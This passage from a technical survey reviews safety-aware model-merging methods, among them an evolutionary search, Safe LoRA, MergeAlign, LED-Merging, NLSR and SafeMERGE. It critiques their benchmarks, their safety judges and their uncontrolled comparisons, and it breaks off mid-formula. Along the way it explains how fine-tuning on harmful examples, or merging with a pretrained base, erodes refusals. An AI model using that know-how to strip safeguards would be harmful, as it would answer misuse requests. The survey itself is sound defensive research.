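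LM-Cocktail did poorly here. Even with safety data, its merge was about as unsafe as MAmmoTH, the worst of the three parents.

### How much of the gain comes from safety data?

Comparing only the two EvoMM rows overstates the effect of safety data. In the three-model TIES merge, adding safety data raised EvoMM's alignment score from 49.1 to 76.6, but grid search reached 76.5 without it. In that case, the safety data mostly repaired damage that tuning on domain data had caused.

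Tuning on domain data lowered alignment, relative to grid search, in seven of the eight EvoMM comparisons, the exception being the SLERP merge of Llama 3 and OpenBioLLM. It usually lowered accuracy too, even though it is supposed to optimise domain skill. Hammoud and colleagues suggest that safety data acts as a regulariser, helping the search settle on better coefficients. A simpler explanation is that the synthetic domain data is a poor target. The expert generated the answers by always choosing its most probable next token, so it assigns them high probability. The easiest way for a merge to do the same is to resemble the expert, including its weak refusals.

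One of the paper's experiments supports the view that the domain data was the problem. For the TIES merge of Llama 3 and OpenBioLLM, Hammoud and colleagues replaced the synthetic questions with real ones from the validation sets of the biology benchmarks and the training set of BeaverTails, but the models in the pool still wrote the answers.

| Data for the search | Synthetic questions: alignment | Accuracy | Real questions: alignment | Accuracy |
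|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain only | 79.8 | 73.2 | 89.7 | 73.8 |
| Domain and safety | 96.0 | 73.6 | 96.2 | 73.8 |

Better domain questions, without any safety data, raised alignment by 9.9 points, about three fifths of the 16.2 points that a reader would attribute to safety data from the paper's main comparison. The remaining gain is 6.5 points with real questions, close to the 6.7 points over grid search. A reasonable estimate for this pair of models is therefore that the refusals contributed six to seven points. That gain is still worthwhile because it removes more than half of the remaining unsafe answers.

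Hammoud and colleagues reported the merge with the best domain accuracy from their grid search, without considering safety. For a pair of models, the grid covered three coefficients and three densities (the share of entries kept) under TIES or DARE-TIES, and ten coefficients under SLERP. Since so many settings are nearly equal in accuracy, a slightly less accurate merge on the same grid may well have been much safer. The paper doesn't include the obvious control, which would be to test every merge on the grid with the unsafe prompts and keep the safest one with acceptable accuracy. This would also use harmful data, but it would need only unsafe prompts and a judge model, not refusals or an evolutionary search.

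The existing results roughly suggest how such a control might do. If the safety-aware merges are compared with the safest merge in each table made without safety data, regardless of merging method, their lead shrinks to 3.2 points for Mistral and MAmmoTH, 3.5 for Llama 3 and OpenBioLLM, and 4.6 for the three models.

### How sensitive the method is to its settings

All of the remaining checks use the TIES merge of Llama 3 and OpenBioLLM.

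Results hardly changed for values of α up to 0.5. At α = 1, which gives refusals and domain answers equal weight, accuracy was 73.4 and alignment fell to 88.9, slightly below the 89.3 from grid search, so the safety data brought no benefit. Hammoud and colleagues chose 0.3 because it gave the best accuracy on this pair, and used it for their other experiments. There is no particular reason for 0.3 to suit other models. The two terms come from different kinds of text, and stock apologies are much easier to predict than medical answers.

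At α = 0 the search uses only the refusals, yet accuracy stayed competitive. This is a little surprising, because such a search should end up back at the aligned model, whose biology accuracy is 68.9. Perhaps 100 steps aren't enough to get there. Some of the refusals may also have come from OpenBioLLM, in which case a mixture of the two models could predict the whole set better than Llama 3 alone.

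More steps pushed the search further towards safety, though not steadily. Alignment rose from 95.7 after 50 steps to 96.0 after 100 and 97.3 after 200, then fell to 96.3 after 300. Accuracy peaked at 73.6 after 100 steps, compared with 73.2, 72.2 and 72.8 after 50, 200 and 300 steps respectively. Hammoud and colleagues conclude that more steps improve alignment but reduce accuracy, and they chose 100. The drop in accuracy after 100 steps is another sign that L_expert is a rough proxy for domain skill.

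The amount of data seems to matter less. With 200 pairs in each dataset, alignment was 95.6 and accuracy 73.7, almost the same as the 96.0 and 73.6 with 1,000. With 500 pairs, alignment was only 93.0. This drop is probably due to chance variation in the data or the search, since 500 pairs are unlikely to be worse than both 200 and 1,000. If chance can move the score by about three points, it could also explain several of the smaller gains in the tables, such as the 1.5 to 3 points for LM-Cocktail. The paper gives one figure per setting and no measure of the spread between runs.

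### The judge and the test questions

In this experiment, Llama Guard 2 both selects the refusals that guide the search and scores the finished merge. If it misclassifies some type of harmful answer as safe, that type can enter the data as a target and then count as a success in the test. A second judge for the final scoring would have caught at least some of these errors.

The judge may also err in the other direction, by flagging harmless answers. When Ma and colleagues checked Llama Guard 3, it flagged many more answers than human labellers did. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* reports a much lower false positive rate for that version than for the models in its comparison, which included Llama Guard 2, so Llama Guard 2 probably flags too much as well. These errors could favour some merges over others, because a judge is more likely to flag a careful, harmless answer about drugs or weapons than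 a short apology. Some of the measured gain could therefore come from merges apologising more often and discussing such subjects less.

The test questions closely resemble the safety data. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) sorts harm into 14 categories, the same 14 topics as in the prompt to Dolphin. The real safety questions came from the training half of the same dataset. Synthetic questions do about as well as real ones (96.0 against 96.2), so a user can skip collecting unsafe prompts. But given this overlap, the result doesn't show that the refusals extend to other kinds of harm, or to jailbreaks. Ji and colleagues took their prompts from the opening questions of conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, and each question appears once, as a static test.

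The evaluation did not measure over-refusal. The accuracy benchmarks all offer a fixed set of answers, and they are usually scored by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to each option, so a merged model that refused ordinary medical questions in conversation could still score well.

### Where the method can't be used

Hammoud and colleagues state that at least one model in the pool must be well aligned, and that the merge depends on how good that model is. They recommend checking every model's alignment before merging. The refusals come from the pool, so a pool without an aligned model would yield hardly any safety data. The models must share an architecture, as in any merge, and also a chat template, the format that marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Templates vary even among models with the same architecture, so the template requirement rules out some otherwise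 possible merges.

A further limit comes from the small number of coefficients. In the earlier two-parameter example, the aligned model was at (2, 0) and the medical expert at (−1, 3), where the first number is refusal and the second is skill. Taking the aligned model as the base, as Hammoud and colleagues do, the expert's task vector is (−3, 3), and every possible merge has the form

$$(2,0) + \lambda\,(-3,3) = (2-3\lambda,\ 3\lambda)$$

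At λ = 0.25 this is (1.25, 0.75), and at λ = 0.5 it is (0.5, 1.5). Each unit of skill gained means a unit of refusal lost, and every merge falls on that line, however much safety data is used to choose λ. Real merges are less constrained, since many of them beat both parents on accuracy, and the density setting in TIES and DARE adds a little freedom. Still, the coefficient scales an expert's whole task vector and can't separate the useful part from the part that weakens refusals. This may be why the merges of Mistral and MAmmoTH stayed so far below Mistral's own score.

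It is also hard to say how the method compares with later ones that do try to separate the two parts. *LED-Merging* (2025), for example, used four general merging methods as baselines, none of them a safety-aware search. Each new merge also needs its own optimisation, as Ma and colleagues note, so a user who replaces one expert has to run the search on the unsafe prompts again.

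## Methods that need no harmful examples (2024 and 2025)

Vendors of open chat models have already trained them to refuse harmful requests and published the weights. Three methods from 2024 and 2025 reuse this safety training, with formulas that use only model weights. Safe LoRA filters a fine-tuning update through the difference between the weights of the vendor's aligned model and those of its pretrained base. MergeAlign adds the same difference to a domain expert model. Pre- and post-tuning merging averages the weights of a fine-tuned model with those of the aligned model it came from.

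### Safe LoRA

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, repair an aligned model after someone has fine-tuned it with LoRA. For each layer they compute an alignment matrix, V = W_aligned − W_unaligned, and use it to build a projection:

$$\hat{C} = V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$$

The method uses Ĉ to project each layer's LoRA update ΔW, then measures the cosine similarity between ΔW and ĈΔW. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, the method replaces the update with its projection. Otherwise, it leaves the update unchanged.

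The unaligned model can be the vendor's pretrained base, so the user needs the base, the aligned model and the LoRA update. Hsu and colleagues also tried an aligned model fine-tuned on a few harmful samples in place of the base. The results were nearly the same, so they made the base the default.

Computing Ĉ takes 2.2 seconds on an H100 graphics processor. The method therefore uses a faster substitute, C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, which takes about nine milliseconds. Here ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries.

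The Safe LoRA paper compares its method with two defences that add safety examples to the fine-tuning data. SafeInstr adds unsafe prompts with safe answers. Backdoor Enhanced Alignment (BEA) adds safety examples containing a secret trigger, which must also be present when the model is used. GPT-4 rated the answers to harmful questions from 1 (safe) to 5. The table shows results for Llama 2 7B chat after fine-tuning on each of three datasets: 100 harmful examples, 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with those 100, and Alpaca with no harmful examples added.

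| Defence | Harmful only: harm score | MT-Bench | Summaries: harm score | Rouge-1 (%) | Alpaca: harm score | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.66 | 4.54 | 2.63 | 50.7 | 2.25 | 5.06 |
| SafeInstr | 1.06 | 5.74 | 1.32 | 50.2 | 2.04 | 5.64 |
| BEA | 1.20 | 5.87 | 1.48 | 49.9 | 2.56 | 5.37 |
| Safe LoRA | 1.06 | 6.34 | 1.30 | 49.8 | 1.09 | 5.62 |

(Rouge-1 measures word overlap with a reference summary.) The comparison on Alpaca, where Safe LoRA looks far better than the others, is uneven. SafeInstr and BEA each got only ten safety examples in every experiment, and Alpaca has about 50,000 records. Hsu and colleagues cite 3% as the share of safety examples that makes SafeInstr work, which would be about 1,500 examples for Alpaca. On the two small datasets, ten examples were enough for SafeInstr to roughly match Safe LoRA on safety.

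Safe LoRA's results were weaker on other models. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, fine-tuned on the summaries and harmful examples, Safe LoRA cut the harm score from 1.65 to 1.27, and SafeInstr cut it to 1.24. On Gemma, Safe LoRA beat both of the other methods, but the harm score fell only from 3.80 to 2.21, and Rouge-1 dropped from 50.0 to 46.5. *SafeMERGE* (2025) ranks Safe LoRA second in utility but behind the other methods in safety (see "Locating safety-critical parameters and layers (2025)").

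The number of layers to project varies too. For the summaries, Hsu and colleagues projected about 11% of the LoRA layers on Llama 2 and about 35% on Llama 3. They found the best balance on Llama 2 by plotting harm score against utility at different thresholds. Tuning the threshold this way requires unsafe prompts.

### Why does the projection help?

In the earlier two-parameter example, the aligned model minus the base was (2, 0), and medical training changed the weights by (−1, 3). Projecting that change onto (2, 0) gives (−1, 0), which deletes the medical skill and keeps the damage to refusal. The method would project this layer because the cosine similarity between the change and its projection is 0.32, just below the threshold of 0.35 that Hsu and colleagues used for the summaries. A projection keeps any change along the alignment direction, whether it points towards refusal or away from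 it. In SubSafe-Merge, Ma and colleagues later did the opposite and removed the part of an update that lies along the safety directions (see "Adaptive tests and a data-free projection (2026)").

Real layers are matrices and V covers many directions, so the outcome is less extreme than in the example. Still, a simpler explanation for the results may be that C shrinks the update. Unlike a true projection, C depends on how large V is. With V = (2, 0), it turns (−1, 3) into (−2, 0) and doubles the damage. With V = (0.02, 0), it gives (−0.02, 0), which practically restores the aligned model. C can't stretch an update by more than V's largest singular value, so if that value is small, projecting a layer nearly deletes its fine-tuning.

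The run on purely harmful data fits this explanation. Hsu and colleagues projected every layer in that run, and the model scored almost the same as it had before fine-tuning, with a harm score of 1.055 (1.058 before) and an MT-Bench score of 6.34 (6.31 before). Safe LoRA may therefore work mainly by choosing which layers to reset. A good control would be to set the fine-tuning update to zero in the same layers and compare the scores.

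When V is square and invertible, Ĉ is the identity matrix, so the exact formula changes nothing. Yet it cut the harm score from 4.66 to 1.18 on Llama 2, where the layers that Hsu and colleagues adapted are square. Either V was close to singular in those layers or the computed inverse was inaccurate.

### MergeAlign

Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, start from a pretrained base θ, a domain expert θ_d and an aligned model θ_a, both trained from that base. MergeAlign adds the two task vectors:

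$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta + (\theta_d - \theta) + (\theta_a - \theta)$$

They describe this as interpolation, but both vectors go in at full strength. Coefficients below 1 gave worse results.

They tested it on two experts built on Llama 3 8B, one for medicine and one for finance, with Llama 3 8B Instruct as the aligned model. The safety columns give the percentage of safe answers to two sets of prompts. Llama Guard 3 judged the answers to 3,021 BeaverTails prompts, and MD-Judge judged the answers to 659 prompts from HH-RLHF's red-team set, which people wrote to provoke harmful answers. Each skill column gives the average score on five benchmarks.

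| Model | Medicine: BeaverTails | Red team | Skill | Finance: BeaverTails | Red team | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 99.3 | 98.8 | 58.1 | 99.3 | 98.8 | 70.8 |
| Domain expert | 67.8 | 29.7 | 61.4 | 79.7 | 53.0 | 74.5 |
| Expert with DPO | 68.5 | 39.6 | 59.5 | 68.5 | 35.1 | 70.4 |
| Expert with ORPO | 81.5 | 45.8 | 59.8 | 83.7 | 49.6 | 74.1 |
| SLERP merge | 95.5 | 92.3 | 62.2 | 96.3 | 92.4 | 73.2 |
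| MergeAlign | 99.7 | 98.3 | 61.3 | 99.7 | 97.9 | 74.1 |

MergeAlign matched the aligned model's safety and kept nearly all of the expert's average performance, but some individual scores changed more. Among the finance benchmarks, ConvFinQA fell from 74.4 to 67.6 and FPB rose from 65.6 to 74.3. The safety tests were static and included no harmless prompts chosen to test for over-refusal.

Thakkar and colleagues also compared MergeAlign with two preference-training methods, DPO and the similar ORPO. They trained each expert with LoRA on 7,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset. Neither method came close to MergeAlign, and DPO made the finance expert less safe than it was before the training. They also tried two ways to improve ORPO on the medical expert. Training all the weights instead of a LoRA raised its BeaverTails safety score from 81.5 to 89.6 but lowered skill to 58.6. Switching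 to Safe-RLHF, a dataset with more informative answers, raised the safety score to 86.1 and skill to 60.3. They didn't combine the two changes or search widely for better training settings, so preference training could probably do better than this, but ORPO's best safety score of 89.6 is still well below MergeAlign's 99.7.

The experts were an easy test for MergeAlign. The pretrained base gave safe answers to 70.9% of the BeaverTails prompts and 22.6% of the red-team prompts, close to the medical expert's 67.8% and 29.7%. Medical training had therefore changed refusals little, partly because the base had few to lose. In the two-parameter example, this means the expert's vector would be about (0, 3) instead of (−1, 3), and adding it to (2, 0) gives the ideal (2, 3). With (−1, 3), MergeAlign would give (1, 3), because its formula doesn't filter out the harmful −1.

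Among the Qwen2.5 7B models, MergeAlign made a code expert safer with little loss of coding ability, but it made the maths expert both less safe and worse at maths. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that mathematical reasoning is unusually sensitive to changes in the weights. This sensitivity could explain the drop in maths skill more easily than the drop in safety. Applying DARE first, with half the entries dropped, helped somewhat but did not solve the problem.

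Thakkar and colleagues find that the merged models are about equally far from the expert and the aligned model, and offer this as another clue to why merging works. For MergeAlign, this only shows that the two task vectors are about equally long, because the merge differs from the expert by exactly the alignment vector and from the aligned model by exactly the domain vector.

Thakkar and colleagues' MergeAlign requires no examples, but later papers sometimes class it as data-dependent because they confuse it with another method. Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025) write in *AlignMerge* that MergeAlign "depends on the coverage of synthetic safety datasets", but they use the name for the method of Hammoud and colleagues, which does generate such data. Ma and colleagues distinguish the two methods and call only the Hammoud method data-dependent.

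### Averaging a model with its earlier self

A pretrained base isn't always public, and an expert may have started from the aligned model anyway. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, need only the aligned model and the same model after fine-tuning:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{aligned}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}$$

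This is the same as adding the fine-tuning task vector to the aligned model with coefficient λ. Farn and colleagues try values from 0.1 to 0.9 and keep the one that does best on the task's validation data, without considering safety.

They fine-tuned three aligned models with LoRA for reasoning, medical advice, code and tool use, with three random seeds each. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), in percent, on the 330 harmful instructions in HEx-PHI, as judged by WildGuard. Before fine-tuning, the ASR was 1.2 for Llama 3 8B, 0.0 for Gemma 2 2B and 9.1 for Qwen2.5 7B.

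| Task | Llama 3: tuned | Merged | Gemma 2: tuned | Merged | Qwen2.5: tuned | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 12.4 | 6.4 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 17.9 | 12.3 |
| Medical advice | 38.9 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 12.4 | 11.1 |
| Code | 11.7 | 4.3 | 5.8 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| Tool use | 3.5 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 8.1 | 9.4 |

Merging helped Llama 3 most, which also had the most damage to repair. In nine of the twelve cases, the merged model scored higher on the task than the fine-tuned one, and in the other three it scored only slightly lower. On Llama 3, for instance, reasoning accuracy rose from 67.8% to 69.2%. Merging also restored much of Llama 3's ability to follow instructions, which fine-tuning had weakened.

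When λ is chosen by task performance alone, the merged model's safety is partly a matter of chance. For the medical Llama 3, the plain average had an ASR of 4.1%, but DARE and SLERP merges of the same two models had 23.4% and 24.3%. DARE's rescaling keeps the expected weights the same as in a plain average, so the gap probably arose because a larger λ scored better on the validation data in those cases. Testing the merges on a few dozen unsafe prompts would have revealed the difference.

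Interpolation is also limited by the models it combines. In the two-parameter example, an expert trained from the aligned model sits at (1, 3), and the merges are (2 − λ, 3λ). At λ = 0.5 this is (1.5, 1.5), which recovers half of the lost refusal and gives up half of the skill. Real merges often avoid the loss of skill, as the task scores show, perhaps because fine-tuning had slightly overshot. But they are at best slightly safer than the aligned model. Qwen2.5 answered 9.1% of the HEx-PHI instructions harmfully before fine-tuning, and its merges ranged from 7.1% to 13.0% across all three merging methods. Interpolation cannot add a refusal that neither model has learned. Farn and colleagues, who did not cover jailbreaks, warn that a merge may inherit the aligned model's unsafe behaviour.

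### The argument from scarce safety data

Farn and colleagues give two reasons for working without safety data. Vendors rarely release their alignment data, and the usual substitute, examples written by other language models, may be worse and may pull the model away from the behaviour the vendor intended. If so, reusing the vendor's weights is better than trying to repeat its training.

Farn and colleagues show that averaging works without added safety data, but they don't test whether it works better than methods that add such data. Their only baselines are dropout and weight decay, two standard ways to limit overfitting, which they chose because neither needs extra data or training. Neither gave much protection. On the reasoning task, Llama 3's ASR on HEx-PHI was 36.0% with dropout and 30.7% with weight decay, compared with 12.4% for ordinary fine-tuning.

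Thakkar and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Their preference training on public data fell far short of a merge with Meta's own aligned model, though a better public dataset closed some of the gap. The comparison doesn't isolate data quality, because Meta also trained for longer and on far more than 7,000 pairs. Still, an ordinary user who merges with Meta's model gets all of these advantages.

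The argument is weaker when the aim is to preserve refusals the model already makes. Ten safety examples did nearly as well as Safe LoRA in two of Hsu and colleagues' experiments, and Hammoud and colleagues got almost the same result from 200 refusals as from 1,000. Teaching an expert to refuse from scratch takes a lot of good data, but preserving or selecting existing refusals seems to take much less.

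### Interpolating towards the pretrained base

Averaging two models restores refusals only if one of them already refuses harmful requests. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) instead average an instruct model with its pretrained base and find that safety scores fall.

The aim is better calibration, so that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Instruction tuning makes models overconfident, and mixing some of the base model's weights back in reduces this. On MMLU-Pro, a hard knowledge test, a merge of Gemma 3 12B with 40% instruct weight had an average gap of 0.22 between confidence and accuracy, compared with 0.53 for the instruct model. The merge was also more accurate, scoring 44.3% compared with 39.8%.

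The safety scores come from ToxiGen, a dataset about hate speech, and higher is better. The instruct weight is λ.

| Model | Instruct | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.5 | Pretrained base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 86.4 | 58.2 | 43.3 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82.8 | 58.1 | 58.5 | 60.3 |

Most of the loss came from the first 10% of base weight. Gemma dropped 28 points, about two thirds of the distance to the base model, while its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell only from 77.1 to 76.2. A user who checked that the merged model still behaved like a chat model wouldn't have noticed the loss.

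However, these scores may not measure refusals. Hu and colleagues describe ToxiGen as a test of generated toxicity, but the evaluation software they used normally runs it as a classification task, in which the model labels statements as hateful or not. The Gemma base model and the first three Gemma merges all score exactly 43.2, as one would expect if they gave every statement the same label. The drop is therefore good evidence that the merges lost something the instruct model had learned about hateful text, but weaker evidence about how they would respond to a request for help with a crime.

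Farn and colleagues move a damaged model back towards the instruct model, which refuses. Hu and colleagues instead move the instruct model towards the pretrained base, which never learned to refuse. In the two-parameter example, their path runs from (2, 0) to (0, 0), so every step loses some refusal. MergeAlign also uses the pretrained base, but only as the point from which it measures the two task vectors, and it keeps the alignment vector at full strength.

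All nine of Hu and colleagues' Qwen2.5 merges scored below the base model on ToxiGen, by 1.0 to 2.5 points. These results don't support their argument that merging with the base adds no new risk, which they base on the model already being public and any merge being "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone". The differences are small, but a merge can also follow instructions much better than a base model, so when it fails to refuse a harmful request, its answer is more useful to someone who wants to misuse it.

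## Locating safety-critical parameters and layers (2025)

MergeAlign and plain averaging treat every weight the same way, so an expert's harmful changes enter the merge along with its useful ones. Two methods from 2025 are more selective. LED-Merging scores individual weights and keeps only the changes that a single task depends on. SafeMERGE tests whole layers and blends a specially trained safe model into those that fail. Both need example answers as well as model weights, so neither is data-free.

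### How LED-Merging selects weights

*LED-Merging* builds its merge on the pretrained base, using the task vectors of an aligned model and one or more experts. For each task, safety included, the user supplies a "location dataset" of questions with answers. The name stands for location, election and disjoint merging:

1. For location, the method scores every weight by how much the task's answers depend on it:

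$$I(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\left|\theta \odot \nabla_\theta L\right|$$

L is the negative log-probability of the answer, and ∇L is its gradient, the rate at which L changes with each weight. The score is essentially the importance score from SafePatching. The method computes it on the same examples in both the fine-tuned model and the pretrained base.

2. For election, it keeps the weights that score in the top share r in both models.
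3. For the disjoint step, it drops any weight that two or more tasks have elected.
4. It then adds each task vector to the pretrained base, multiplied by a merging coefficient, but only at the weights that the task still holds.

Suppose a model has six weights and r is one half. For safety, weights 1, 2 and 3 score highest in the aligned model and weights 1, 2 and 5 in the base, so the method selects 1 and 2. For maths, weights 2, 4 and 5 score highest in the expert and weights 2, 4 and 6 in the base, so it selects 2 and 4. Because weight 2 is selected for both tasks, the method assigns it to neither. The merge takes weight 1 from the aligned model and weight 4 from the maths expert, and the other four keep their pretrained values. A weight selected for both tasks therefore takes its value from a model that was never trained to refuse, rather than from the aligned model.

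(The printed formula for the disjoint step removes nothing when there are only two tasks, because it considers only groups smaller than the full set. The step changes the two-model results a great deal, so this is presumably a slip in the notation.)

The LED-Merging team presents the method, which involves no training, as an alternative to safety training that needs labelled data. But the location step also needs labelled examples. Neither the paper nor its project page identifies the safety examples or gives their number, so readers can't tell how little harmful data would be enough or whether the examples resemble the test prompts. Unsafe prompts with refusals would be the natural choice, since the score needs an answer for each question.

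### Results on Llama 3

The main experiment merges Llama 3 8B Instruct with a maths expert and a code expert. SORRY-Bench is another public set of harmful prompts, and MBPP tests how well models write short Python programs. Model Stock, one of the baselines, averages the models' weights layer by layer without accounting for safety. All figures are percentages.

| Model | HarmBench ASR | SORRY-Bench ASR | GSM8K | MBPP |
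|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 21.50 | 18.67 | 81.05 | 1.00 |
| Maths expert | 42.00 | 50.60 | 79.00 | – |
| Code expert | 61.25 | 90.40 | – | 33.60 |
| Task arithmetic | 32.00 | 38.44 | 13.12 | 21.80 |
| TIES | 41.25 | 46.44 | 53.01 | 50.20 |
| Model Stock | 23.25 | 17.78 | 52.92 | 47.80 |
| LED-Merging | 20.75 | 10.44 | 52.39 | 44.60 |

LED-Merging was the safest merge on both tests, but it beat Model Stock by only 2.5 points on HarmBench. That is ten answers out of 400, which chance could explain. The gap on SORRY-Bench is larger and more convincing, as is the HarmBench gap without the code expert. There, LED-Merging had an ASR of 21.0 and Model Stock had 36.0, though Model Stock scored ten points higher on GSM8K.

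The abstract claims that LED-Merging keeps 95% of utility and gives the GSM8K score of 52.39 as its example. The maths expert scored 79.00 on its own, so the merge kept 66.3% of that, a figure the main text also reports. On MATH, a harder benchmark, the score fell from 36.72 to 15.08, so the merge kept only 41%. Code scores held up better, but average retention across the four maths and code benchmarks was still only about 81%, and that includes an MBPP score well above the code expert's. The other model families lost similar amounts on GSM8K, with the Mistral merge keeping 67% of its maths expert's score and the three-model merge at 13 billion parameters keeping 72%.

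The GSM8K loss on Llama 3 is also not a tradeoff for safety, because the aligned model scored 81.05, slightly more than the maths expert, while every merging method in the comparison scored below 60. Someone who wanted a safe model for school maths would have done better to use Llama 3 8B Instruct without merging. The merge makes more sense for code, although the aligned model's score of 1.00 on MBPP is so low that it probably reflects an answer-formatting problem.

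### What the Mistral ablation adds

The LED-Merging team tested each step by changing or removing it in a merge of Mistral 7B Instruct with a maths expert.

| Version | HarmBench ASR | SORRY-Bench ASR | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 54.75 | 53.11 | 50.19 | 9.74 |
| Maths expert | 46.00 | 69.56 | 75.36 | 27.32 |
| Full method | 16.00 | 24.22 | 50.34 | 14.20 |
| Election from fine-tuned model only | 58.00 | 83.77 | 54.13 | 13.12 |
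| Election from pretrained base only | 35.25 | 47.33 | 50.64 | 13.30 |
| No disjoint step | 63.00 | 85.33 | 72.93 | 23.18 |

Without the disjoint step, the merge kept 97% of the expert's GSM8K score but was less safe than either parent. Adding the step cut the ASR by 47 points, but it also cut the GSM8K score by 22.6 points, back to the aligned model's level. The full merge still gained something on MATH. The merged model is much safer than Mistral Instruct but has only a little of the maths skill that was the reason for merging.

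The size of the effect is surprising, because dropping a contested weight also discards the aligned model's change to it. In the earlier two-parameter example, the aligned model's vector was (2, 0) and the expert's was (−1, 3). If both tasks elected the first weight, LED-Merging would give (0, 3), with less refusal than the (1, 3) from simply adding the vectors. For Mistral to come out safer, the expert's changes to the contested weights must have reduced safety more than the aligned model's changes improved it. If so, keeping only the aligned model's changes to those weights might work better still. The team didn't test this variant.

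It is also unclear why the merge refuses much more than either parent model. Perhaps the aligned model's safety changes work better without the rest of its chat training. The merge could also have become too cautious in general, but the paper doesn't test harmless prompts, which would reveal this. The team does leave out the safety scores of merges that had stopped following instructions, including the two ablations that chose weights at random or with Wanda, a different scoring method.

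The mask ratio r gives the user some control over the balance between safety and math performance. On Mistral, a ratio of 0.1 for safety reduced the ASR to 7.75% with a GSM8K score of 42.38, while ratios of 0.5 or more raised GSM8K to as much as 53.68 and the ASR to over 25%. The team chose the ratios and coefficients for each merge by grid search, and the paper doesn't mention using a separate set of prompts for the search or repeating it for the ablated versions. Some of those versions might therefore do better with their own settings.

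### Do safety and skill use the same weights?

The disjoint step matters because safety and skill share many of their high-scoring weights. *LED-Merging* measures this overlap on Llama 3 8B by comparing the top 20% of weights for safety with the top 20% for maths or code. It uses the Jaccard index, which divides the number of weights in both sets by the number in either. Two unrelated sets of this size would have an index of about 0.11. The team found substantial overlap in most layers, and more in the attention layers than in the MLP layers (the other main part of each transformer block).

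This limits what masking can achieve outside the two-parameter example, where refusal and skill had separate coordinates. The Mistral ablation gives a rough estimate of the overlap's effect.

The overlap may partly come from the score itself, though. A weight that matters for producing fluent English will score highly on any set of questions and answers, whether about bombs or arithmetic. Such weights would look contested without being specific to either task. Comparing the scores with those from ordinary text would help distinguish these general weights from task-specific ones.

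Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonAny*, give another reason to doubt that the weights with high scores are the right ones for maths. They added parts of the task vector of a model trained for long step-by-step reasoning to the Qwen2.5 7B base. Adding only the 10% of entries with the lowest gradients gave a GSM8K score of 83.2, while adding the entries with the highest gradients made performance collapse. They ranked weights by gradient alone, whereas LED-Merging multiplies the gradient by the weight, and their expert was a different kind of model. Still, if reasoning depends on low-gradient weights, LED-Merging would discard many of them, which could explain some of its losses in maths.

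Yang and colleagues also ran LED-Merging as a baseline, merging this reasoning model with a safety-tuned Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. The merged model scored 0.36 on HarmBench, where lower is safer, compared with 0.08 for the safety model and 0.46 for the reasoning model. On GSM8K it scored 72.5, compared with 87.2 for the reasoning model. Task arithmetic did worse on both, with 0.40 and 62.2. These results for LED-Merging are much weaker than the original ones. They come from a paper that promotes a rival method, but two of its authors also worked on LED-Merging and should have known how to run it. Yang and colleagues used recommended settings, and searching for the best settings for each merge might have improved the results.

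### Patching the damaged weights

*NLSR* (neuron-level safety realignment; Yi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) also locates safety weights, here to repair a single fine-tuned model. It starts with two versions of a model, one with basic safety training and one with further preference training, and extrapolates beyond the second to get a reference model that refuses nearly every harmful request. It then finds the 20% of the reference model's LoRA weights that matter most for safe answers and copies them into the fine-tuned model, mainly in the layers where it and the reference model differ most. After Llama 3 8B was fine-tuned on a sentiment task with 5% harmful examples, it answered 56.6% of harmful questions unsafely. NLSR cut this to 20.4% and Safe LoRA only to 52.1%, with task accuracies of 95.2% and 94.0%. Yi and colleagues call NLSR training-free, but training the two starting versions required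 2,000 questions with harmless answers and 2,000 preference pairs that include harmful answers. A good part of the gain comes from the reference model, because without the extrapolation the share of unsafe answers on a news classification task was 44.4% instead of 29.9%. The scoring method mattered less than in LED-Merging, and Wanda did about as well as the gradient score. This is probably because NLSR leaves the unselected weights unchanged, while LED-Merging resets them to the pretrained base.

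### How SafeMERGE selects layers

*SafeMERGE*, by Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, also repairs an aligned model after LoRA fine-tuning. It combines Safe LoRA's test, which uses only existing weights, with a second model trained on harmful data.

The user first tunes a separate copy of the aligned model on unsafe prompts with safe answers. This gives a safe update ΔW_s for each layer, next to the update ΔW_f from the ordinary fine-tuning. The method then applies Safe LoRA's cosine test to each layer, where C = VVᵀ/‖V‖ and V is again the aligned model minus its pretrained base:

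$$\rho = \cos(\Delta W_f,\; C\,\Delta W_f)$$

If ρ is below a threshold τ, SafeMERGE doesn't project the update, as Safe LoRA would, but averages it with the safe update:

$$\Delta W_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\Delta W_f + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta W_s$$

Layers that pass the test keep their fine-tuning unchanged. The best thresholds were 0.7 for Llama 2, 0.75 for Llama 3.1 and 0.65 for Qwen2, with α at 0.8 for the Llama models and 0.7 for Qwen2. A "layer" is one adapted matrix, and the Llama models have 64 and the Qwen models 56. SafeMERGE merged 28 layers in Llama 2, 29 in Llama 3.1 and 34 in both Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, or 44% to 61% of the total. Merging only eight layers made the models much safer.

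Djuhera and colleagues describe the flagged layers as those whose updates have become orthogonal or opposed to the safety direction. But, like Safe LoRA's projection, the test can't tell opposition from agreement. The sign of ρ is the sign of

$$\langle \Delta W_f,\; VV^\top \Delta W_f\rangle = \|V^\top \Delta W_f\|^2$$

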